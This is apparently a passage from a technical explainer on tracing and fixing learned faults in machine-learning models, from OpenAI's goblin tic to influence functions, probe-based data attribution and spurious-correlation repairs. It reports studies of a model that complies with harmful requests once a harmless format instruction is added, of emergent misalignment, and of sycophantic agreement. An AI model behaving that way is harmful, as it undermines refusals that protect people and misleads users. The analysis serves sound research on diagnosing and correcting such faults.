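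This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI therefore tracked the mentions during training in both conditions and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion. The rates themselves could still be very different. If both tripled, for example, one might go from 3% to 9% and the other from 0.04% to 0.12%.

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so rewarded answers that mentioned goblins could teach the next model to mention them more often. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

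OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it from the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

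### Correlation and cause in the goblin case

Most of this evidence is correlational. The paired comparison is the strongest part because it holds the task constant, but two answers to the same task differ in more than one word. A playful answer is more likely to mention a goblin and to score well on a reward for playfulness, so the reward might have responded only to the style. OpenAI could have tested this by changing "little goblin" to "little nuisance" in the same answer and scoring both versions. If playfulness raised the score, filtering out creature words would still leave a reward that could reinforce some other tic.

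Withdrawing the personality changed the model's instructions but not what it had learned. To test the reward, OpenAI could train two copies from the same starting point, one with the Nerdy reward and one without it, and count mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations. A second pair, fine-tuned with and without the creature examples, would test the feedback loop. OpenAI reports neither experiment. It removed the reward and filtered the data together, so even if a later model never mentioned goblins, it would be unclear which change had worked.

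In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on how the habit spreads, using small open models. They fine-tuned each model to mention goblins under one system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, then measured mentions under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. When the training prompt was Playful Mentor, which sounds closer to Nerdy, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit spread much less.

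When a model had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, later goblin training under three other prompts left an average gap of 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the earlier stage. Some narrowing is expected, because the model already mentioned goblins everywhere. But the earlier stage also made later sycophancy training spread more widely, reducing its gap from 20.7 to 7.4 points. These results suggest that reused outputs may have mattered more in the goblin case than direct leakage from the Nerdy training. The inference is tentative because Zhao and colleagues trained on written examples, whereas OpenAI suspected a reward.

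### Estimating the influence of each training example

OpenAI could search its data for the word "goblin", but many faults have no such keyword. An investigator must then find which training examples made a particular output more likely. The direct test is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the results, but testing every example this way would take as many training runs as there are examples. An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining.

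Suppose ordinary training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples. At that point the examples' pulls on the parameters cancel out. Removing example z takes away its pull, which is 1/N of its gradient ∇L(z), the list of rates at which its loss changes with each parameter. The parameters then settle at a new minimum. How far they move depends on how steeply the average loss curves around θ*, which a matrix H, the Hessian, records:

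change in parameters ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on the output under investigation, q, gives

change in loss on q ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If the result is positive, removing z would make q less likely, so z supported it.

The formula only approximates the effect of removing a training example, as a model with one parameter shows. Suppose training finds the number closest to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimising half the squared error. The answer is their average, 4, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing 10 will change the answer by (4 − 10)/5 = −1.2. The average of the remaining numbers is 2.5, so the actual change is −1.5. The formula underestimates the change because it treats the removal as a tiny adjustment. With thousands of numbers, this error would be negligible.

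The formula has worse problems in neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train that far and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Researchers can make the calculation possible by adding a constant along the diagonal of H, but the result then estimates something slightly different. H is also enormous, with about 48 trillion entries for the seven-million-parameter pneumonia network described earlier. Practical methods therefore ignore H or approximate it, as K-FAC does one layer at a time.

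Even an exact answer could mislead someone looking for the source of a fault. At the first hospital, the X-rays of 450 diseased patients have markers. Together, these X-rays produce the shortcut, but removing any one of them would barely change the model, so each would have almost no influence.

### Testing influence functions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of harmless ones. Llama 2 complied with about 90% of new harmful requests after training on a mixture, but with less than 1% after training on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples as a group were clearly responsible. The researchers then checked whether the example with the highest estimated influence on a harmful answer was one of those 20.

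When half the training examples were harmful, three versions of the method were right at least 92% of the time on Llama 2. When only 8% were harmful, the same three were right 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3% of the time, no better than picking at random. On Mistral 7B, they were right 10% to 21% of the time. A simpler method, which looks for training examples that produce similar internal activity, was right at least 96% of the time on both models. The task suited this method because the harmful answers resembled the harmful examples. It might do worse on a fault whose cause doesn't resemble the symptom.

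Sindlinger and colleagues built a stricter test with GPT-2-type models. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or could teach a certain fact. They kept only test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the first model's correct answers depended on the removed sentences. They then tested whether the influence function could find sentences of that kind in a sample of about five million.

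For each test case, sentences were ranked by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on an incorrect one, which removes the effect of whatever the two versions share. The table gives the best result among the methods tested.

| What the model had learned | Share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained it |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" | Up to 86% |
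| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | Up to 51% |
| Matching "himself" or "herself" to its subject | 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of a country | Up to 35% |

BM25, the word-matching formula from the opening section, found the right sentences every time for "himself" and "herself", but did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other constructions. Many of the sentences counted as misses were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, about two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences in one analysis mentioned only one of the two things involved, such as Paris without France.

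K-FAC was the most consistent method, and ignoring the curvature gave the worst results. The researchers trained each model only once, on no more than 5.6 billion tokens, a small amount by current standards. An influence ranking seems to help someone choose which examples to read first, but it is too unreliable to justify deleting examples without a further test.

### Goodfire's probe for preference data

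Xiao and Aranguri (2026) made that further test in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Aranguri works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and the research reports on Goodfire's own method. They studied OLMo 2 7B, a language model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. They examined its training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which used 378,341 pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

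Before DPO, the model almost always refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them when they came alone, but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Xiao and Aranguri tested 120 prompts with 100 answers each and found that 7.63% of the answers were harmful. Nobody had planted the fault, so it is a more realistic test than most.

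To trace it, they represent both the fault and each training pair as directions in the model's internal activity. Let a(p, r) be the average activity at one layer while the model from before DPO reads prompt p and answer r. The two difference vectors are

fault: b = average of [a(p, harmful answer) − a(p, harmless answer)] over 150 prompts

training pair d: v = a(p_d, accepted answer) − a(p_d, rejected answer)

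The vector b is the probe. A pair's score is the cosine of the angle between b and v, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A pair with a high score should push the model towards the fault. To check b, the researchers added it to the earlier model's activity while the model was answering. Harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% when the request included a format instruction, and barely changed when it did not.

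In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. One accepted answer was a mock-medieval insult. The developers of OLMo 2 had collected answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to grade them. The fault came partly from these grades, which were a poor proxy and sometimes ranked a harmful answer above a refusal.

Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top-scoring pairs, or swapped their accepted and rejected answers, and repeated DPO from the same starting point. They tested the probe against LESS, which compares gradients, and against a language model that judged how toxic each answer was. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after retraining; the unmodified data gave 7.63%.

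| Ranking method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Random choice | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

The probe did best when the researchers removed or swapped 30,000 pairs. They report reductions of 63% from removal and 78% from swapping. When they removed only 3,000 pairs, both other methods did clearly better, and LESS was also far ahead when they swapped 12,000. A developer who wanted to delete as little data as possible would have had reason to choose one of the other methods.

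Removing pairs at random gave anything from 6.67% to 8.18%, so a gap as small as the one between 3.10% and 3.30% may be due to chance. The published error margins cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful answers by about a third, perhaps because reversing 8% of the labels weakens all the effects of DPO training. Part of the 78% reduction therefore probably has nothing to do with choosing the right pairs. Swapping 30,000 pairs also lowered scores on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, whether the probe chose the pairs or they were picked at random.

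Removing all the pairs from certain source models also reduced harmful answers. For each ranking, Xiao and Aranguri found the four language models whose accepted answers were most overrepresented in the top 3,000 pairs, then removed every pair that involved them. Choosing the models with a variant of the probe, which scores a pair by its closest match among the 150 prompts instead of the average, reduced the rate of harmful answers to 1.17%, a cut of about 85%. Choosing them with the standard probe reduced it to 2.33%. In both cases, the four models had supplied about a quarter of all accepted answers. Xiao and Aranguri report no control that removed four models at random, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the choice of models. The four models chosen from the judge's ranking had supplied only about 8% of accepted answers, and removing them still reduced the rate to 3.03%.

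Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. According to Goodfire's own post about the work, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the saving applies once the probe exists. To build it, the researchers generated 8,000 prompts and collected 100 answers to each prompt from each of two versions of the model, both with and without a format instruction. That comes to 3.2 million answers for a language model to score, although they needed only enough of them to find 150 suitable prompts. The researchers also used these 150 prompts for LESS, but didn't need them for the judge.

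### Attributing an answer to internal features

To find out what happens inside a model when it misbehaves, developers can examine the features identified by a sparse autoencoder, described in the previous section, but there may be millions of them. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI set out a quick way to find the few worth testing. Researchers at OpenAI had previously looked for the features whose activity differed most between a faulty model and a sound one. That method needs two models, and the feature that differs most may not be the one that causes the fault.

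Their method asks how much less likely an answer would be if a feature were no more active than usual. Let a be the model's internal activity at one token of the prompt, ā the average activity over many prompts, and d the feature's direction, a vector of length one. The feature's strength is s = a · d, and its usual strength is s̄ = ā · d. If L is the loss on the answer, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability, then resetting the feature changes the loss by

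ΔL = L(s̄) − L(s)

Calculating this exactly would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million features. But if the loss changes at a steady rate between s and s̄, a straight line is a good approximation:

L(s̄) ≈ L(s) + (∂L/∂s) × (s̄ − s)

The slope ∂L/∂s equals g · d, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole activity a. Substituting this gives the attribution

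ΔL ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

A single backward pass through the model gives g, and each feature's attribution then follows by multiplication. Suppose the slope is −0.5 and the feature is 3 units above its usual strength. The attribution is 1.5, so resetting the feature should make the answer about 4.5 times less likely. A feature gets a high attribution only if it is unusually active and makes the answer more likely.

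Many features support any fluent answer. To filter them out, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and subtract one answer's feature attributions from the other's. They average the difference over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of answers. Feature activations on the prompt are the same for both answers, so only the gradients differ.

The straight-line approximation fails when the slope changes between s and s̄. Suppose an output follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and a feature has raised s to 6 from its usual value of 0. The curve is almost flat at 6, so the formula predicts that resetting the feature would lower the output by 0.015. The output would actually fall from 0.998 to 0.5. A feature that fully determines an answer can therefore look unimportant, much as a gradient heatmap can miss a marker that determines the diagnosis. Integrated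 gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation can give a better estimate here.

The researchers tried the method on two faulty models. The first had learned from inaccurate health advice and had begun to misbehave on unrelated subjects. The second sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they used pairs of good and bad answers to choose 100 features, with 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second. They tested each feature by suppressing it in the faulty model or strengthening it in a sound one, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. For both models, more of these 100 features changed the behaviour than of the 100 chosen by the older method, and the average effect was larger.

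The same feature ranked first in both studies. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers by 53% in one and undesirable agreement by 40% in the other, the largest effects of any feature tested. The words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

Surprisingly, one feature can drive two such different faults, but strengthening a feature shows only that it can produce a behaviour. Strengthening a feature for extreme language, for example, might make almost any model give worse answers. Suppressing features in the faulty model is better evidence of what caused its fault, and for many of the chosen features, doing so reduced the fault. Neither experiment identifies the training examples that led the model to use the feature this way.

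### Removing the suspected cause

To establish what caused a fault, developers have to remove the suspected cause, keep everything else the same and check whether the fault disappears. They can test a training example or reward by retraining without it, and an internal feature by suppressing it while the model runs. Of the investigations above, Xiao and Aranguri's comes closest to this standard because they retrained after every change and included random removals for comparison.

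Testing a suspected cause by retraining requires a control model trained on the same amount of data. In the two-hospital example, engineers could test the marker's role by removing 400 diseased patients with markers and 400 healthy ones without. That leaves 50 X-rays for each combination of disease and marker, so the marker no longer predicts disease. But a model trained on only 200 X-rays could differ from the original for many reasons, so the engineers should also train one on 200 chosen at random from the full set, where the marker would still predict disease about 90% of the time. If only the model trained on balanced data stops following markers, and does so with several random seeds, the imbalance is very probably the cause.

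If a fault persists after investigators remove a suspected cause, that cause may still have contributed, because something else may be enough to sustain the fault. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that linked the two parts of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. On the facts that their Wikipedia collection covered, accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The model may have learned the facts from sentences that the filter missed, or guessed them from related ones. Investigators may have to remove several suspected causes together, then put them back one at a time.

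Retraining also requires access that few people have. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive family of open models with the necessary training data and intermediate versions. They repeated only the final stage of training, and they studied only one fault thoroughly because each test needed a full DPO run. A company with a much larger model can experiment on a smaller version first, but it still has to check the result on the model that people use.

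## Retraining a model to stop relying on a known cue

Once tests have confirmed that a model relies on a misleading cue, developers can retrain it in a way that makes the cue less useful. The methods differ mainly in the information they require. Some need a record of the cue for every training example, while others need only the place or time each example came from, or a person who recognises the cue on sight.

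### Giving every group the same weight

The simplest method applies when developers know each example's group. In the two-hospital example, ordinary training counts every X-ray equally, so the 900 on which the marker agrees with the diagnosis outweigh the 100 on which it doesn't. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight that depends on its group g:

w_g = N / (number of groups × n_g)

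Here N is the total number of examples and n_g is the number in the group. The two groups of 50 X-rays get a weight of 1,000/(4 × 50) = 5, and the two groups of 450 get 0.56. Each group then counts as 250 X-rays.

With these weights, the marker is equally common in diseased and healthy patients, so its log-odds fall from 2.20 to ln(250/250) = 0. The lung reading is right 85% of the time in every group, so its log-odds stay at 1.73:

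log-odds of disease = 0 ± 0 ± 1.73

The new classifier bases its predictions on the lungs and is right for 85% of patients in every group, including those at the second hospital. On the first hospital's old held-out test, it also scores 85%, five points lower than the classifier it replaces. The additive model lost the same amount when an editor deleted its marker term.

Reweighting also makes training noisier, because 100 of the hospital's 1,000 X-rays now carry half the total weight. The effective sample size, commonly calculated as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), is 360, so the hospital's estimates will be about as uncertain as if it had 360 equally weighted X-rays. That is still better than removing X-rays until the groups are equal, which left only 200 in the earlier test of the marker's role.

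### Group DRO

This calculation assumes a classifier that cannot memorise its training data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied large networks that can. They used three data sets described earlier: Waterbirds, where the cue is the background; CelebA, where the task is hair colour and the cue is gender; and MultiNLI, where negation words suggest a contradiction. With standard settings, ordinary training reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the training examples, even in the worst group. On new examples, worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7% respectively. When a training loss is already almost zero, multiplying it by 5 makes little difference.

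Reweighting also fixes the weights in advance, although some groups may be harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g, it looks for the parameters that solve

min over θ of [max over g of L_g(θ)]

which is the same as

min over θ of [max over q of Σ_g q_g × L_g(θ)]

where the weights q_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues alternates between two updates. For an example from group g with loss ℓ, it computes

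q_g ← q_g × exp(η × ℓ), then divides all the weights by their sum

θ ← θ − ε × q_g × ∇ℓ

where η and ε set the sizes of the steps. Suppose all four groups start with a weight of 0.25, and the loss is 0.1 in the two large groups and 2.3 in the two small ones. With η = 1, one update for each group raises the weight of each small group to 0.45 and lowers the others to 0.05. A smaller η makes the change more gradual.

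In the two-hospital example, Group DRO produces the same lung classifier as reweighting, because the lung reading is equally accurate in every group. The methods would differ if, for example, diseased patients without markers had milder disease that was harder to see. Reweighting would still count that group as a quarter of the data, while Group DRO would keep increasing its weight.

Group DRO has the same weakness as reweighting when the network can memorise every training example. With standard settings, it raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds but hardly changed it on CelebA or MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues therefore increased the penalty on large parameters to at least 1,000 times its usual strength, so that the image networks could no longer fit every example. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Under the same penalty, ordinary training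 did even worse, with 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA, because networks that couldn't fit every example lost accuracy on the small groups. The stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI, but stopping training early did.

Small groups are also easier to overfit, so the researchers tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. In the two-hospital example, this term would be three times as large for a group of 50 as for a group of 450. Adding it raised the Waterbirds result from 84.6% to 90.5%.

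In a final comparison with settings tuned for each method, reweighting did nearly as well as Group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and somewhat worse on CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI, reweighting reached only 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and Group DRO (77.7%). The researchers think reweighting overemphasised the rarest group in MultiNLI at the expense of the others.

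### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned to recognise the relevant features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images with ordinary backgrounds and 94% when plain grey replaced those backgrounds. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. The first network could therefore recognise the birds almost as well, but it gave the background too much weight.

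Kirichenko and colleagues called their repair Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a score.
3. Collect a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group, preferably ones the network has not trained on.
4. Fit a new last layer to these examples using logistic regression, with a penalty that drops unhelpful features.

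If the network for the first hospital had one internal feature for the marker and another for the lungs, the method would change the marker's weight from 2.20 to 0 and leave the lungs' weight at 1.73. The rest of the network would also stay the same, so the method takes minutes even for large models.

Retraining the last layer cannot recover evidence that the network never learned. In the earlier experiment with stacked images, networks seemed to use only the handwritten digit and ignore the photograph below it. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this with several kinds of lower image. When the digit always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%, but a new last layer could often recover the other evidence from the network's features. Retraining was much less effective for photographs of cars and trucks, where the cues differed most in complexity. If the digit did not match the label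 in even 1% of the training images, the network also learned to tell the photographs apart.

### Environments without group labels

Often nobody has recorded the cue, but the developers know where or when each example was collected. They can use this information to group the examples into "environments" for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method proposed in 2019. IRM tries to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

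Suppose the first hospital's X-rays come from two years. In the first year the marker matched the diagnosis 95% of the time, and in the second 85%. The best weight for the marker is 2.94 in the first year and 1.73 in the second, while the best weight for the lungs is 1.73 in both. Only the lungs pass IRM's test. A practical version adds a penalty to the loss L_e in each environment e:

total loss = Σ_e [L_e(f) + λ × (∂L_e(s × f)/∂s at s = 1)²]

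The derivative measures whether making all the model's scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in that environment. It is zero if the scores already suit the environment.

The method fails if the environments are too alike. If technicians had used markers in the same way in both years, the marker would look as stable as the lungs. The method can also discard good evidence. A better X-ray machine in the second year might raise the accuracy of the lung reading to 90%, and the best weight for the lungs would then differ between years, as it does for the marker. Large networks cause the same problem as in Group DRO, because once a network has memorised the examples, the loss and its derivative are close to zero in every environment, whatever features the network uses.

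### Training twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't need group labels or environments for the training data. Developers first train a model briefly, treat the examples it misclassifies as likely members of the small groups, and give those examples more weight when they train the final model.

At the first hospital, a model that followed the marker would misclassify exactly the 100 X-rays that need extra weight. Giving each nine times the weight of the others would make the marker useless, because 50 × 9 = 450. At 20 times the weight, the marker would become evidence of health, with log-odds of −0.80. If the first model trained for too long, it might memorise the exceptions and make no mistakes to collect. Its mistakes would probably also include any X-rays with wrong diagnoses, and the second model would then concentrate on those.

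Developers therefore have to choose the weight and the length of the first training run, which normally requires a validation set with group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly every method in this field uses such labels for tuning, even if not for training, and argue that developers who have labelled examples should train on them too. Their table of worst-group accuracy supports this, since JTT did worst of the three repair methods on every data set. CivilComments is a set of online comments in which mentions of certain identities are associated with the label "toxic".

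| Data set | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

DFR needed group labels only for the validation set, whereas Group DRO needed them for all the training data as well. Both methods usually lowered average accuracy. On Waterbirds, for example, DFR averaged 94.2%, compared with 98.1% for ordinary training. That drop is similar to the five points lost at the first hospital.

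### Telling the model what to ignore

A person who knows what the cue looks like can provide more direct guidance. One method, called Right for the Right Reasons, asks the person to outline the part of each image that should not matter. Training then penalises attributions in that region, for instance with

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ (∂S/∂x)²

where S is the model's score and the sum covers the pixels x inside the outline. This suits a marker in a corner. It would not have solved the problem in the pneumonia study, where most regions of an X-ray could reveal the hospital. A model may also satisfy the penalty while still using the marker, because the gradient is close to zero wherever the score has levelled off.

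Other methods work on the network's internal activity. Someone takes examples with the same label, such as diseased patients, and subtracts the average activity without the marker from the average activity with it. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction v that represents the marker. Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) then replaces the activity a of every example with

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

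where z is the average activity of examples without the marker. All X-rays then have the same amount of the marker direction, so later layers cannot use it to tell patients apart.

The projection can fail in the two-hospital example because the original classifier treats a missing marker as evidence of health. After the projection, every X-ray looks unmarked, so the classifier labels every patient healthy, just as it did at the second hospital. To correct this, developers would have to fine-tune the later layers and freeze the earlier ones, which could otherwise learn to represent the marker in a new direction. If the directions for the marker and the lungs overlap, the projection also removes some of the lung evidence.

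A related method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), fine-tunes the model with an extra penalty instead of editing the activity. The penalty is λ × (∇S · v)², where ∇S is the gradient of the score with respect to the activity. The model can still represent the marker but should stop responding to it.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds training examples. A generative model alters each image just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and a human expert labels the result. If removing only the marker from a diseased patient's X-ray makes the classifier predict "healthy", the expert still labels the image diseased, and CFKD adds it to the training data as an example of a diseased patient without a marker. If the lungs have changed and the expert agrees with the classifier, CFKD discards the image. Unlike the other methods in this comparison, CFKD can therefore work even if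 the original data contain no counterexamples.

When a model's internal features are readable, a person can judge them directly. In SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024, someone reads descriptions or examples of the sparse-autoencoder features that most affect a classifier and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task. This needs no examples in which the cue and the label disagree, but its success depends on the features being easy to interpret. That was a problem in the experiment by Vitry and colleagues, where hair shape was only a partial sign of gender. Achara and colleagues also adjusted models without retraining them, by weakening image regions linked to a shortcut and strengthening those linked to the task. This generally reduced differences between groups, but to find the regions they had to train two further models, both on roughly balanced data.

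### A comparison with eight counterexamples

The smallest training group in Waterbirds has 56 images, and the smallest groups in CelebA and MultiNLI have more than 1,000 examples. A hospital studying a rare disease may have far fewer. Delzer and Bender compared five methods under these harder conditions, using small image classifiers trained from scratch.

Four of the five data sets were built in two versions. In Squares, an artificial task, the label is the brightness of a small square and the cue is the brightness of the background. CelebA Smiling has a watermark whose opacity varies with the label, and CelebA Blond uses gender as the cue. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue with and without cancer, from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. The fifth data set, Follicles, has a natural cue, which is size. The classifier must judge the maturity of ovarian follicles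 from their layers of cells, but mature follicles also tend to be larger.

Each version of the first four data sets had 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images in each class, which left two small groups of mismatched images, one per class. In the asymmetric version, the cue was split evenly in one class and 98% to 2% in the other, which left one small group. Every small group had eight training images and two validation images.

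Held-out accuracy did not show how badly ordinary training had failed. On symmetric Squares, the classifier scored 97.5% on the validation images, but its worst-group accuracy on the test images was 1.8%. The table gives the average of the four groups' test accuracies before and after each repair. Methods that need group labels were given the true ones. A classifier that used only the cue would average about 50% on the symmetric data sets.

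| Data set | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
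| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD did best on six of the nine data sets and was the only method that helped much with gender. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it left average accuracy unchanged but reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because judging the altered tissue images requires an expert.

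CFKD also benefited indirectly from examples that the other methods never saw, because the researchers replaced the human expert with a second classifier that they had trained on balanced data. A real expert would have had to judge four altered versions of each of 1,000 images, and might have made more mistakes. Bender was also the lead author of the paper that introduced CFKD, so an independent replication would be valuable.

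The comparison put the two older methods, DFR and Group DRO, at a disadvantage. The researchers fitted DFR's new last layer to training images to avoid giving it extra data, although Kirichenko and colleagues had found that held-out images work much better. On most data sets this meant 32 images, and the classifier usually labelled all of them correctly already, which left almost no error to learn from. DFR came second on Follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the classifier started with 81.6% accuracy on them. Group DRO normally trains a model from the start, but here it had to repair one that had already memorised most of its examples. The results are therefore good evidence about repairing an existing model with very little data, but weak evidence that Group DRO and DFR are worse in general.

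### Discovered labels and unreliable tuning

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with group labels from SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering method described earlier. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine data sets, and in one of those five, only 20% of the images in one small group belonged there. Across the five data sets, the average calculated from the published results was 63.7% before repair and 85.0% with CFKD, which needs no group labels.

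| Source of group labels | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 69.6% | 71.0% | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| SpRAy | 65.7% | 70.2% | 74.3% | 75.8% |

The losses look modest, but they exclude the four data sets on which SpRAy failed. Some results improved with the worse labels, which suggests that chance played a large part. On Follicles, for example, P-ClArC rose from 76.6% to 78.3%.

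Much of that chance came from tuning. Each method has settings to choose, such as the layer in which P-ClArC removes the cue, and the researchers kept the settings with the best average group accuracy on the validation images. With two images in a small group, the group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A poor model that is right 30% of the time in each of two small groups has a 0.8% chance of getting all four images right. If a developer tried 100 such models and their errors were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one would get all four right. A good model that is right 85% of the time would have only a 52% chance of doing so.

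The settings that worked best on the validation images were not always the best on the test images. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC worked best on the test images when it removed the cue at layer 6, but on the validation images layer 1 worked best. On Follicles, the chosen version of P-ClArC scored 76.6%, while another way of calculating the cue's direction would have given 81.1% with all other settings the same. RR-ClArC has the most settings to tune, and with SpRAy's labels on CelebA Smiling, the 20 models that scored best on the validation images had widely varying scores on the test images. DFR and Group DRO have few settings, so there were fewer chances to pick a model that scored well on the validation images by luck.

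A hospital with ten counterexamples might therefore do better to choose a method with few settings than to search hundreds of combinations. Collecting more counterexamples for validation would help every method, including ordinary training.

### Why benchmarks disagree

Delzer and Bender note that in earlier benchmarks, including those by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and by Yang and colleagues, ordinary training sometimes matched or beat specialised methods. Their own results seem to contradict this, since nearly every repair helped. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the tasks used to test the methods.

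Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained models on data from several sources and tested them on a source left out of training. They did not specify which cue would change, so a specialised method had little more information to use than ordinary training did. In the 2026 study, the researchers knew the cue and tested reliance on it. Ordinary training also had far more room for improvement in that study. With eight counterexamples and no pretraining, some classifiers got almost every case in their worst group wrong.

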